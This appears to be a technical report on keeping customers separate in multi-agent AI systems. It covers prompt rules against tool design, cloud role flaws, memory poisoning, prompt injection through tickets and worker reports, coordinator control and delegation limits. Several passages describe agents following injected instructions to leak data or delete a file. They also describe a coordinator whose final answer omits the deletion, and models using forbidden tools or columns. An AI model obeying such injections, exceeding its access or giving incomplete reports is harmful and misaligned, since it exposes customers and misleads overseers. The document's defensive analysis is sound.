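In the experiment, no leak passed through the tool with either the prompt rule or the missing argument. For the missing argument, this follows from the tool's design, because the agent has no way to name another hotel in a call. The prompt rule depends on the model obeying it, and 33 trials give only a rough estimate of how often models disobey. The true rate could be as high as about 10%. If it were 1%, there would still be a 72% chance of seeing no failures in 33 trials.

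Fifteen of the 33 trials also provide little evidence that the rule works, because they used GPT-5.6 models, which had refused the same request without any rule. Only Claude's results show an effect. It leaked in all 18 trials without the rule and in none of the 18 with it. That effect is large enough to make the rule worth having, but it comes from one model and one kind of request.

Other experiments have found prompt rules less reliable. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, gave three models a list of the tools they were allowed to use and 200 tasks designed to lead them to use others. Llama 3.1 8B chose a forbidden tool in 4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11.5% and Qwen 2.5 7B in 37%. When a proxy hid the forbidden tools from the models, the rate was zero for all three. The proxy also checked each call, in case a model named a tool it had not been shown.

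These rates probably overstate the danger, because Uppala's main test forced the models to choose a tool. In a separate test that let them decline, Haiku called no tool for 99% of the requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. All three are small models, and larger ones may follow the rule more closely.

Hiding tools is a form of least privilege, but it doesn't separate customers, because an agent serving customer 417 uses the same invoice tool as one serving customer 302. To keep the customers separate, the company has to prevent the model from choosing the customer number.

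Some agents write their own database queries, which makes a rule in the prompt harder to follow. Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested this on 53 databases. They gave each model a question, a job role and a list of the columns that role could use. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.6% of cases on the easiest questions and 17.8% on the hardest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke them in 4.9% to 13.3% of cases. The models broke the rules even though nobody was trying to trick them, and did so more often when a question required joining more tables. Queries that join tables are also the ones where a missing filter does harm.

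Some of these violations would not have exposed data, because Fei and colleagues also counted cases in which the model should have refused but wrote a query using only permitted columns. In one set of questions, these cases made up about two thirds of GPT-5 mini's violations. In the rest, the model tried to read forbidden columns, which a database with its own access rules would have blocked. They recommend keeping enforcement in the database.

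The study also tested two common remedies. Leaving forbidden columns out of the database description reduced violations for several models, but GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. It often guessed the names of the missing columns or answered a different question instead of refusing. Training one open model on examples cut its violations from 37% to 4% on familiar databases, but the model then wrongly refused about 20% of all requests. Either remedy may reduce the number of failed queries, but neither can replace a filter that the model can't control.

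### When the log names the wrong agent

Some agents in the hotel experiment used credentials issued to a different trial, and the server recorded their actions under that trial. As a result, a Claude trial that had stayed within its limits appeared to have followed an injected instruction. Baig and colleagues found the mistake by comparing times, since each trial lasted only a few minutes.

Many companies' logs have the same weakness. If an instance in the support company's cell 9 used a credential belonging to cell 10, the log would show the call as coming from cell 10. Engineers might then shut down the wrong instance and leave the hijacked one running. The company can reduce this risk by also recording something the agent cannot choose, such as which virtual machine sent the call, and alerting engineers when the machine and the credential don't match.

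The hotel system's log also doesn't record which filter the system applied to a query, though it does record which tables the query read. If an agent reads records from the wrong hotel, but one the user is allowed to access, the log entry looks the same as one for the right hotel. A useful entry would include the tenant the session was working on and the tenants whose records the query returned.

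### What the filter cost in the hotel database

Filtering can add little delay. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, the permission check added 19 milliseconds, about 14 of which went on confirming the user's identity. The delay was much longer in the hotel system, mainly because its users may have several hotels and its database wasn't set up for such queries.

A database finds records quickly by using an index, a sorted list that lets it jump straight to one hotel's rows. If a filter passes every row's hotel number through a function to check whether it is permitted, the database has to go through the whole index instead. On the largest indexed table, with three permitted hotels, such a query took 5,781 milliseconds. A query that put the three hotel numbers in a small temporary table and looked up each one returned the same result in 101 milliseconds, about 57 times faster.

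The faster form helps only if the table has an index on the hotel number, and about a fifth of the tables had none. PostgreSQL users face a similar problem. Supabase's *Row Level Security performance* explains that the database checks the rule against each candidate row, so the checks take longer when a query scans more rows.

The live hotel system applies the filter in the application, so it doesn't use the faster form. Its queries took longer as the number of hotels grew and slowed sharply between 10 and 15 hotels. The table compares it with the stronger method, which uses views.

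| Hotels in scope | Live system, milliseconds | Filtered views, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,378 | 186 |
| 3 | 444 | 383 |
| 10 | 1,065 | 892 |
| 15 | 10,005 | Not measured |
| 20 | 10,117 | 1,549 |

When a query covered 15 hotels, the database switched to a different index and scanned far more rows. Queries for a single hotel were also slow in the live system, because the database used another inefficient method for them. Baig and colleagues attribute the slowness to the lack of an index combining the hotel number with the marker for deleted records. The filter that hides deleted records caused about 90% of the extra time in a query covering three hotels. They could not test adding the index because they had only a read-only copy of the database. Another company's database might switch at a higher or lower number, or not at all.

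Opening a new connection for each request added another 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical filtered query. Baig and colleagues measured this over a VPN, an encrypted link between networks, so a tool server next to the database would probably connect much faster. They don't reuse connections because a reused one may still carry the previous user's scope. A company can reuse connections and avoid most of the delay by clearing the scope between requests, but a mistake in the clearing would expose one customer's records to another. The Cockroach Labs code reuses connections but limits the scope to a single transaction, so the database discards the scope before the next request begins.

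## What still connects cells that look separate?

Suppose the support company has given each of its 20 cells its own credentials, database and virtual machines. The cells still depend on roles that someone set up, services that a cloud provider runs, and the same model with the same instructions. Through any of these, one cell may leak data to another, gain authority over it, or pass it instructions, meaning text or code that changes what the other cell's agent does. A company has to check for all three, because a boundary that stops customer records from leaving may still let instructions through.

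### Roles that cover a whole account

AWS offers a starter toolkit for AgentCore, its service for running agents. With one command, a developer can create an agent's running environment, a memory store, a repository for its software and a role. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that this role's permissions covered the whole account instead of the one agent. An agent with the default role could:

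- read and change the stored memory of every other agent in the account
- run code in any of the account's code interpreters, which have roles of their own and may be allowed to do more than the agent
- download the software of other agents and of unrelated programs, including any settings stored with it
- start any other agent, even one with broader permissions.

Data, authority and instructions could therefore all cross between agents. Running each session in its own virtual machine did not prevent this, because the role gave access through AWS's APIs. An agent needed the identifier of another agent's memory to access it, but this was little protection because the same role gave access to files containing such identifiers.

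Unit 42 reported the problem on 17 November 2025. AWS replied the next day that it was investigating, and it asked for more details on 14 December. On 28 January 2026, it said that the toolkit's roles do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". AWS also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing.

In its reply, AWS treats this as a development tool that companies should not use in live systems. A company that writes its own roles is unaffected, but a developer in a hurry may keep the default. An agent with too many permissions works just as well as one with the right ones, so nothing prompts anyone to remove the extra permissions. Unit 42 does not report any real attack that used these roles, or how many companies run them in production.

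If the support company ran all 20 cells in one account with the default roles, a hijacked instance in cell 9 could read the agents' memories of all 1,000 customers. With a separate account for each cell, the same default roles would expose only the 50 customers in cell 9. The company should also limit each agent's role to the exact memory, interpreter and repository it needs, to reduce the harm within each account.

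Unit 42 also showed the problem on Google Cloud, where an agent on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building agents, could endanger a customer's entire cloud environment. Google responded by revising its documentation to explain which resources, accounts and agents the platform uses. A company that divides its agents needs that information because a managed service may create identities that the company did not request.

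### Agents that run in the same environment

Even narrow permissions give little protection if agents run their code in the same place. Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build customer service chatbots, and developers can add Python code to them in Code Blocks. According to *Rogue Agent*, a report the security company Varonis published on 7 July 2026, all the chatbots with Code Blocks in one Google Cloud project ran that code in a single environment. Google managed the environment, and customers could not see into it or control it.

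A company could limit a developer's editing rights to one chatbot, but code added to that chatbot could alter the program that ran the code for all the others. In tests on its own systems, Varonis could read other chatbots' conversations and make those chatbots send messages, such as a request to re-enter a password.

Two other safeguards failed. Some companies had set up a service perimeter to stop data leaving, but the shared environment was outside it and could connect to any address on the internet. The customer's logs did not record the change to the shared program, so a company with the right permissions, a perimeter and complete logs could still have noticed nothing.

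To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed permission to edit at least one chatbot, so a customer typing into the chat could not have done it. The Hacker News (2026) concludes that the realistic attackers were insiders and people who had taken over a developer's account. The flaw also appears not to have crossed project boundaries, since Varonis describes control over the chatbots in one project but not in others. If so, giving each cell its own project would have confined the harm to one cell.

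Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished the work in June. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), a Google Cloud spokesperson says the company has "fully mitigated" the problem, knows of no customer harmed by it, and doesn't need customers to do anything. Varonis also knows of no attack, but says both companies recommend checking past chatbot changes for anything suspicious. The lack of known victims is weaker evidence than usual that no attack happened, because an attack would have left little in the logs.

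Customers could not have repaired the shared environment themselves, but they can ask a provider which parts of a service it runs separately for each project and which it shares among projects or customers. The researchers also obtained a credential for an account that Google used to run the service. The account had few permissions, but if Google had given it more, the flaw might have reached beyond the customer's project.

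### One missing rule in a shared database

tl;dv, a company that records and transcribes online meetings, kept details of all its customers' meetings in one database. The database groups similar records into collections, and access rules decide who may read each one. BobDaHacker (2026) reported in *tl;dv (Too Lazy; Didn't Validate)* that any signed-in user could read the collection of meetings, which held 181,874 records from 84,312 users at 35,003 email domains, including government domains from 23 countries.

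The meetings collection had no rule to separate one customer from another, but most of the database was properly closed. Hamamoto (2026) writes in *Why Tenant Isolation Breaks Later* that the researcher's requests to nine other collections, including transcripts, recordings and notes, were refused.

The exposed records included the identifier needed to join each call, though not what people had said. BobDaHacker found about 1,000 meetings in progress at any one time and joined two, including a Malaysian Ministry of Education meeting with more than 157 participants. tl;dv replied that an organiser had to admit the visitor by hand. Because the records still provided a way into a live meeting, Hamamoto argues that a company should judge the sensitivity of data by what someone can do with it, not by what it contains. The token that PocketOS's agent found in a file would be highly sensitive by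 that test.

BobDaHacker and tl;dv disagree about how long the records were open. BobDaHacker reported the problem on 28 January 2026 and told the company in February, March and July that it was still not fixed. tl;dv's chief technology officer, Allan Bettarel, says there were two separate faults. He says the company fixed the first months earlier, which outside testers confirmed, and fixed the second within 24 hours of discovering it. Bettarel accepts blame for not keeping BobDaHacker informed. If Bettarel is right, the same part of the system failed twice, and the company has decided to stop using that database service.

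A system that needs a separate rule for every collection becomes harder to secure as it grows. Suppose each new collection has a 1% chance of going live without its rule. With ten collections, the chance that at least one is open is about 10%, and with 100 it is about 63%. Hamamoto recommends a general rule that refuses all access, with exceptions for what each user needs. A forgotten exception then causes an error instead of a leak. The general rule doesn't help if an exception is too broad.

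A separate database for each cell limits the damage in either case. If the support company creates all 20 databases from one template, a rule missing from the template will be missing from all 20. But a customer in cell 9 could read only the records of the other 49 customers in that cell, because nothing in cell 9 connects to the other databases.

### Memories, search indexes and other copies

If customers share an agent's memory, a conversation with one can change how the agent treats the rest. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on protecting agent memory, argues that saved notes act as instructions, because the model treats them as examples of how to behave. An agent usually adds notes after every conversation, so anyone who can talk to it can influence what it saves.

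Suppose cells 9 and 10 share a memory of how agents solved earlier tickets. A malicious ticket leads an instance in cell 9 to save a note that a certain type of refund needs no checking. Three weeks later, an instance in cell 10 finds the note and skips the check. This happens even though the first instance never had access to cell 10 and its virtual machine shut down long ago.

*SMSR* cites an earlier attack on shared memories that succeeded in about 98% of attempts. That attack was tested on GPT-4 and Claude models of the time, so the figure is a poor guide to current models. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect an agent's memory. It also finds that saving and retrieving more notes helps an agent with long tasks but gives an attacker more opportunities.

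Separate memories for each customer would stop notes from passing between customers. The agent would still remember a customer's earlier tickets, but it could not use a solution found for one customer to help another. To share some of those solutions, the support company could have a person turn the useful ones into help articles that every cell can read and no agent can edit.

Search indexes can leak even if the search program checks permissions, because the check depends on a label identifying each document's owner. Hamamoto warns that the label often disappears when software makes a new version of the data, such as a summary, a table of totals or a temporary copy for faster access. A summary of the month's most common complaints might draw on 30 customers' tickets and have no owner listed. The agent could then include one customer's information in its answer to another's ordinary question,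 and the log would show a normal request.

Hamamoto, whose company sells a product for searching internal documents, supports this with reasoning but no measurements. Hamamoto proposes keeping a separate index for each tenant, copying the owner's label onto everything made from the original, and checking the labels again just before the text goes to the model. The support company could also make the last check reject any text without a label. That would block some harmless material, but it would show which programs lose the labels.

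### Tool servers that write as well as read

A shared tool server can carry instructions in one direction and data in the other. Willison discusses a 2025 demonstration by the security firm Cato that used Atlassian's tool server. An outsider submitted a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee had an agent process the ticket, the agent followed the instructions using the employee's permissions. It could then copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

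The demonstration involved an outsider and one company's staff, but the same thing could happen between cells. Suppose the support company's tool server lets an instance read only its own cell's tickets but add comments to any ticket. A hijacked instance in cell 9 could comment on a ticket in cell 10, and the agent there would read the comment as part of its work. Reviewers who checked only who can read customer data would miss this.

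The tool server should therefore take the ticket number from the session when it writes, just as it takes the customer number when it reads. Giving each cell its own tool server adds further protection, because that server has no connection to the other cells' tickets.

### The control plane and the identity provider

The control plane creates every cell and sets its permissions, so whoever controls it can change the boundaries between cells without breaching them. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent may have no access to sensitive data but still be able to approve access for someone else. That agent would not appear on a list of everyone who can open customer records.

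If the support company uses an agent to set up cell 21, the agent needs permission to create roles, and it could use that permission to create a role with access to every cell. A permission ceiling can prevent this, as long as the agent cannot change the ceiling. A safer option is for the agent only to prepare the change and for an engineer or a fixed program to apply it.

An agent that manages the control plane should also not read text written by customers. This is hard to ensure because error messages and logs often quote that text. If the company asks an agent to read the central logs and repair whatever is wrong, an error message could carry text from a customer's ticket to the one agent with authority over all 20 cells. The company could split the work between an agent that reads logs but changes nothing and a program that accepts only a short list of repairs.

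The identity provider is a similar weak point, because every cell accepts its tokens. Anyone who obtains its signing key can pose as any customer. The company can give each cell its own key and have the cell reject tokens signed with any other, so that a stolen key opens only that cell. But an intruder who takes over the service that holds all 20 keys can still open every cell. Agents need no access to that service except to have it check tokens.

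### Influence through a shared queue

Agents can also affect one another when every permission is correct. Suppose the support company's instances cannot pay refunds above $500, so they put larger requests in a shared queue, where a finance agent reads and pays them. An instance in cell 9 has no access to the customers in cell 10, but it can write a request that names one of them. The finance agent serves all 1,000 customers, so it may pay that request. An instance whose own permissions cover 50 customers can therefore affect all 1,000 through the queue.

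Parisel proposes a way to find such links before a system goes live. It treats agent U as able to influence agent V if U can write to something that V reads. Two agents that can talk directly count as influencing each other, even if one only gives the other tasks, because the reply may also contain instructions.

Many of these links are harmless, so the theory measures how far apart the agents' permissions are in the company's structure. It arranges the company as a tree, with the whole company at the top, divisions and departments below it, and individual files and queues at the bottom. The distance between two resources is

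d = F / 2^(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both, counting the whole company as 0. F runs from 1 to 2 and depends on the more sensitive of the two. For resources with F = 1.75, the distance is about 0.014 if they belong to the same team at depth 3, and 0.875 if they have nothing in common but the company.

The strength of U's influence on V is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. The company chooses a threshold and ignores weaker links. An agent's effective permissions then include those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others:

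effective(U) = direct(U) ∪ direct(V), for every V that U can influence.

Parisel applies this to an invented company with ten agents. The threshold is 0.219, the distance between sensitive resources in Finance and Engineering. Five links run through shared queues. The table lists each agent by its main task.

| Agent that writes | Agent that reads | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates interest rates | Reads a signing key | 0.219 | Counts as influence, no further problem |
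| Writes settlement notes and audit packages | Reads build records | 0.875 | First agent's permissions are too widely spread |
| Makes wire transfers | Reads a release list | 0.219 | Flagged: the first agent can also approve the second one's access |
| Requests a release | Decides on the request | 0.219 | Flagged: the first agent supplies evidence for a decision on its own request |
| Decides on the request | Requests a release | 0.014 | Below the threshold |

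The fourth link is evidence that one agent writes and another relies on. An agent seeking access to a release writes the supporting evidence, and a second agent reads it and decides whether to grant access. The first agent can't approve the request, but it can mislead the second agent into approving it.

Parisel also sets a limit of 0.5 on how far apart any one agent's effective permissions may be. Two of the ten agents exceed it, but all four agents in the flagged pairs are within it. A company that reviewed the agents one at a time would have approved all four.

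Nobody has tested the method on a real system, so we don't know how many dangerous links it would miss or how many harmless ones it would flag. The example's results also depend heavily on the threshold. Three of the four links that count, including both flagged ones, are exactly at the threshold, so raising it from 0.219 to 0.22 would exclude all three.

Parisel acknowledges other gaps. The distance is the same whether an agent reads a file or deletes it. The theory ignores the order of events, and a link shows only that influence is possible, not that any data moves.

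Customer cells 9 and 10 do the same work for the same department, so they would probably be close together in the tree. A link between them might have a strength of only 0.014 and fall below the threshold, even though the company wants to prevent this kind of link. The company could set the threshold to zero, so that every shared queue counts, and use the theory's option to list the cells as areas that must stay apart.

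Even without the formulas, a company can list every place where an agent can write and note which agents read it. The support company could then have its refund queue add the cell number from the writer's credential to each request, and have a fixed program reject any request for a customer outside that cell. It could also limit requests to an invoice number and an amount, since a free-text field could hold instructions for the finance agent. An agent that collects results from several cells creates the same kind of link, so its messages need similar limits.

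### The same model checking its own work

A shared model can make many cells fail at once and weakens any check in which one copy reviews another's work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one model may all fail on the same input, so a company cannot count on one agent to make up for another's failure.

Suppose the support company has a second agent review each refund before the payment leaves the cell. If the first agent approves a refund because of a misleading invoice, a reviewer that runs the same model may well approve it too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about errors in general, and cites an experiment by Barrak in which one agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents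 corrected only a small fraction of the earlier mistakes.

More copies of the same model may not help either. In the prediction experiment by Begin and colleagues, a market of ten honest agents running the same model was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent. The difference is within the margin of error, but the nine extra agents brought no visible benefit. The errors of two copies had an average correlation of 0.68 across four model families, but the figure varied by model and was 0.83 for Mistral's.

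Using a different model for the reviewer helps, but the reviewer is less independent than it looks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. A majority vote among five of the programs improved reliability less than half as much as a vote among five independent programs would have. The paper also cites evidence that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself.

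These results come from forecasting and programming, so they don't measure how often two models would be misled by the same malicious ticket. The support company would have to test both the agent and its reviewer on the same misleading invoices to find out. A fixed rule, such as refusing any refund larger than the original payment, doesn't share the model's weaknesses.

### Instructions and updates that reach every cell

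Every instance also starts with the same standing instructions and tool descriptions, often from a single file. Anyone who can edit that file can change what all 20 cells do. Some companies let agents revise their own instructions after a mistake. If the revisions go into the shared file, a hijacked instance in cell 9 can affect every other cell the next time an instance starts there. The same is true of shared program code and the template the cells use to create their virtual machines.

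Agents can suggest changes to these files, but they should not have permission to save them. Each cell can keep its own approved copy, so that a change to the shared original has no effect until someone releases it to that cell.

Releasing changes gradually limits the harm from a faulty update, but it also delays repairs to weaknesses that outsiders already know about. If the company updates one of its 20 cells a day, the last cell stays vulnerable for 19 days after the first is safe. For an urgent repair, the company could update one cell, then four, then the remaining 15, with a few hours between steps. A faulty repair would still affect only one cell if the fault appeared quickly, and the weakness would be fixed in every cell within a day.

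## How can an agent do a task that spans several cells?

Some tasks need access to more than one cell. A hotel group may want to compare bookings across its hotels, and a company may have to patch the servers of 200 customers. When a region fails, someone has to move its customers to another region, and anyone tracing an intruder may need to look in any cell.

In the earlier count of tickets, with a separate cell for each customer, a failure would still harm an average of 6.1% of customers. Nearly all of that harm came from the 60 tasks in every 1,000 that crossed a boundary and went to an instance with access to every customer. If the company could do those tasks in one customer's cell at a time, and each failure stayed in its original cell, the average would fall to 0.1%. How close a company can get depends on what each task needs.

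### Combining results or acting in many cells

The hotel comparison needs only results. Each hotel's cell can work out its own occupancy rate and send out one number, so no agent has to open the bookings of two hotels. (In most trials of the hotel experiment with a tenant argument, the agent answered such a request by opening the other hotel's records.)

The patch has to go to 200 places, but what an agent learns on one customer's server hardly matters on the next. Moving customers out of a failed region also involves several cells, and the order matters because the new region must be running before the router sends anyone there. Engineers can write down that order long before a region fails.

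Tracing an intruder is harder to divide, because what the investigator finds in one cell determines where to look next. A sign-in from an unfamiliar address in cell 3 may look harmless until the same address turns up in cells 8 and 14. But tracing requires only read access. Locking the stolen accounts is a separate job, done once the company has a short list of them.

### Five designs, from the widest reach to the narrowest

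| Design | Reach at any moment | Reach over the whole task | What passes between cells | Delay | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing credential for every cell | Every cell | Every cell, before and after the task too | Anything the agent has read | None | Contain a hijacked agent |
| Credential for named cells, issued for one task | The named cells | The named cells | Anything the agent has read there | One approval | Follow a lead into another cell without a new approval |
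| One cell at a time, with a new credential and a cleared context | One cell | The named cells | A list of finished cells | One approval, then the sum of the cells' times | Compare records from different cells |
| Coordinator with one worker per cell | One cell per worker, but every cell it can give orders in for the coordinator | The named cells | Orders and reports | One approval, then the time of the slowest cell | Keep cells apart if orders and reports are free text |
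| Read-only store of combined figures | The figures | The figures | Figures chosen in advance | None, but figures may be a day old | Change anything, or answer a question nobody planned for |

To create a task-limited credential, a person approves a list of cells, an action and an expiry time, and a separate service then issues it. The list should come from a record that the agent can't edit, such as an inventory of which servers run the faulty software. If the agent draws up the list, a hijacked agent can add cells, and an approver looking at 200 names is unlikely to notice five more.

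When an agent visits cells one at a time, each visit should start in a new instance, as each ticket does, so that nothing the agent read in cell 3 is still in its context when it works in cell 4. A fixed program can keep the list of finished cells.

The store of combined figures suits the hotel group. Every night, a fixed program in each cell calculates the agreed figures and sends them to the store, which the agent reads without access to any cell. The company still has to control who sees which figures, and totals can reveal what a single customer spent. If the store gives the total spending of 50 customers one day and of 49 the next, anyone who sees both totals can subtract to find the missing customer's spending.

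### Patching 200 customers' servers

Suppose the support company manages one small server for each of 200 of its customers, ten in each of its 20 cells, and the software on all the servers needs an urgent patch. Each patch takes three minutes. Getting approval takes 30 minutes, and starting a new instance with its own credential takes two. The table compares three designs. Its last column is the number of servers within reach multiplied by the hours that access lasts. The coordinator's figures assume that the coordinator can't be used to give the workers other orders.

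| Design | Time to finish | Servers one hijacked instance can reach | Server-hours of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance with a credential for all 200 | 10.5 hours | 200 | 2,000 |
| One cell at a time | 11.2 hours | 10 | 100 |
| Coordinator with 20 workers at once | 1 hour | 10 | 100 |

If a log file on one of the servers contains text that hijacks whichever instance reads it, that instance can damage all 200 servers with the task-limited credential, but only ten in the other two designs. Visiting the cells in turn takes only 40 minutes longer than using a single credential, so there is little reason to use the single credential for this task.

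The coordinator saves about ten hours, which also improves security because each server remains open to attack until it is patched. But 20 workers acting at once would install a faulty patch on all 200 servers before anyone noticed. If the company patches one cell first, checks it and then starts the other 19 workers, the job takes about 1.6 hours and a fault that is immediately apparent affects only ten servers.

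### What a coordinator reaches without a credential

A coordinator splits a task and hands the parts to workers. In the patching job it needs no credential for any server. But if the coordinator is an agent and the workers carry out whatever it writes, someone who hijacks it can have them do anything their own credentials allow:

reach(coordinator) = its own access ∪ ⋃ access(w), for every worker w that obeys it.

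A coordinator with 20 workers that can each change ten servers can affect 200 servers through its orders. If each worker instead holds a credential for all 50 customers in its cell, the coordinator can affect 1,000 customers. These totals come from applying Parisel's rule about influence through shared queues to the coordinator's orders.

Instructions can also travel from a worker to the coordinator through the worker's report. A worker reads files and messages that outsiders may have written. If reports are free text, a hijacked worker in cell 9 can put instructions in its report. The coordinator reads all 20 reports together before writing its next orders, so those instructions may end up in the other 19 cells.

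*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how the coordinator in Claude Code combines its workers' findings before it assigns the next phase of work. This is useful because the coordinator can change its plan in response to what the workers find, but it also lets text from one worker reach the others.

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) showed in *OMNI-LEAK* that text returned by one worker could steer both the coordinator and a second worker into leaking private data, even though the system enforced access controls. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) adds that a compromised worker can corrupt the combined result without giving any instructions, because the coordinator builds its answer from what the workers return.

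Sending a second worker to check the first may not help. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for a summary of a web page that contained a planted instruction to delete a file. The first worker deleted the file and returned the summary. A second worker, sent to verify the summary, read the same page, confirmed the contents and carried out the same instruction. The coordinator accepted both reports, and its final answer did not mention the missing file. The check did not cover the first worker's actions. This was one run with one family of models, so it does not show how often such a check fails.

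Splitting a task can also make a model less cautious, because each worker sees only part of the task. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to 13 arrangements of agents. Most of the multi-agent arrangements were more vulnerable than a single agent, and no design was always safer.

### Fixed orders and typed answers

The support company can close both routes by removing free text. For orders, it writes a few task templates in advance, such as "install patch P on server S". The coordinator chooses a template and fills in the blanks, and a fixed program in each cell rejects any patch or server that isn't on the approved list. A hijacked coordinator could still order an approved patch at a bad time, but it could not order a worker to copy a customer's files.

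Reports can be just as narrow. For each server, the worker returns only a version number and one of four words (patched, unnecessary, failed or unreachable), so the report can't contain an instruction.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of restriction in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* by splitting an agent in two. One half reads untrusted text but cannot act. It can pass only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list to the other half, which acts without ever seeing the text. In the shopping test, for example, the reading half turned each product review into two scores from 0 to 10.

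| Task | Success, ordinary agent | Success, split agent | Injections that worked, ordinary agent | Injections that worked, split agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a product | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging a meeting | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing a software bug | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did not reduce success in the first two tasks, where the actor needs only scores and time slots. In bug fixing, it reduced the number of successes by a third. The reader could pass on a category of bug and the relevant line numbers, but Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to the absence of the explanations in the original reports, which often matter to the repair. Patching resembles arranging a meeting, since a few fixed answers are enough. Tracing an intruder is closer to fixing a bug, and an investigator who received only numbers and categories would probably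 miss things.

Typed answers can be false. A hijacked worker can report that it has patched a server when it hasn't, so the company should have a separate program check the version numbers. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and found that choosing the right fields for bug fixing took considerable testing. A number can also reveal confidential information, so typed reports protect the other cells from instructions more reliably than they protect the sender's data.

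Templates also stop the coordinator from adapting. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that a plan made before anyone reads the untrusted material can't use information found later, unless the system allows replanning or some restricted feedback. Suppose four of the 200 servers run a customised version that the patch doesn't fit. The workers can only return "failed" to the coordinator, so an engineer has to look at those four. The workers can leave the engineer a written explanation that the coordinator can't read.

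### Authority that can only shrink

An agent may start other agents to help it, and a poorly designed system could give a new agent more access than the one that started it. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes an authorisation system and proves that it prevents this. A gateway outside the model checks every action. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway gives the new agent access only to resources that both the delegator's scope and the new agent's role allow.

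Each resource r also has a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1, for how much harm its misuse could do. Each agent has a ceiling, β_max, on the total it may use up, and starts with whatever its delegator has already used. The maximal blast radius of agent p is

BR_max(p) = R(p) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_used(p)},

where R(p) is the set of resources in the agent's scope. In words, it contains every resource that is in scope and that the agent can still afford.

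Suppose the coordinator's scope covers servers in all 20 cells. Its ceiling is 1 and it has used 0.3, so it has 0.7 left. An ordinary customer's server scores 0.2 and a hospital's scores 0.6, so the coordinator can reach either kind. It now starts a worker for cell 9. Muruaga's default reduces the ceiling to 70% at each step, so the worker's ceiling is 0.7, and subtracting the 0.3 already used leaves 0.4. The worker can't reach the hospital's servers in cell 9, and it can change only two of the ordinary ones before its budget runs out. A company that wants all ten patched would have to set a higher ceiling.

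The theorem, which Muruaga calls blast radius monotonicity, states that along any chain of delegation

BR_max(pᵢ) ⊆ BR_max(pᵢ₋₁).

The new agent can reach only resources that its delegator could reach, because its scope is a subset of the delegator's. Its ceiling is no higher than the delegator's and it has used at least as much, so it has no more left to use.

Because each worker's maximal blast radius lies inside the coordinator's, the coordinator's contains all of them combined. This matches the earlier result for a coordinator that holds no data credentials. To limit the whole tree of agents, the company has to limit the coordinator's scope to the cells on the approved list.

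The theorem assumes that scope narrows at every step, that each agent inherits what its delegator has spent, and that the scores are the same for everyone in the chain. It does not cover an attacker who can change the gateway or its policies. The theorem allows the limit to stay the same from one agent to the next, so a company that gives every role access to everything meets its conditions but gains no protection.

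It also doesn't add up what several workers do in parallel, because it follows a single chain. If 20 workers each have 0.4 left, they can use 8 between them unless the gateway also keeps a shared total.

Muruaga's system has other checks, including a list of actions that an agent may not combine in one session, such as reading confidential files and sending external email. In a standard set of test attacks, these checks blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. Of 510 attacks meant to do direct harm, often with a single action, 60.4% succeeded even with the full list, because the action was within the agent's scope. The system doesn't check whether the details of a permitted action are right, so it would let an agent authorised to make payments send one to the wrong person.

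It also cannot connect actions in different sessions. An agent that visits cells one at a time starts each visit as a new session with an empty history, so it could read a file in cell 3 and send its contents out from cell 4 without breaking the rule. Clearing the context prevents this only if nothing else, such as a shared file, carries the contents across.

In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the protection lowered task success by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions.

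### Choosing permissions from the task description

Someone has to decide what each task-limited credential should cover. An engineer can do that for one large patch, but not for 10,000 tickets a month. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a small language model could make these decisions.

Noyan used 600 invented tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task's label listed which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or sending external email. The model learned from 500 tasks and then chose permissions for the other 100. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, for a total of 31 points, and measured how many points each method removed.

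Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the total. Departments are a poor guide to what an agent needs, because each one does many kinds of work. Also limiting agents to the permissions the model chose for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%. That left an agent with about 4.9 of the 31 points on average, and only about half a point was for permissions the task didn't need.

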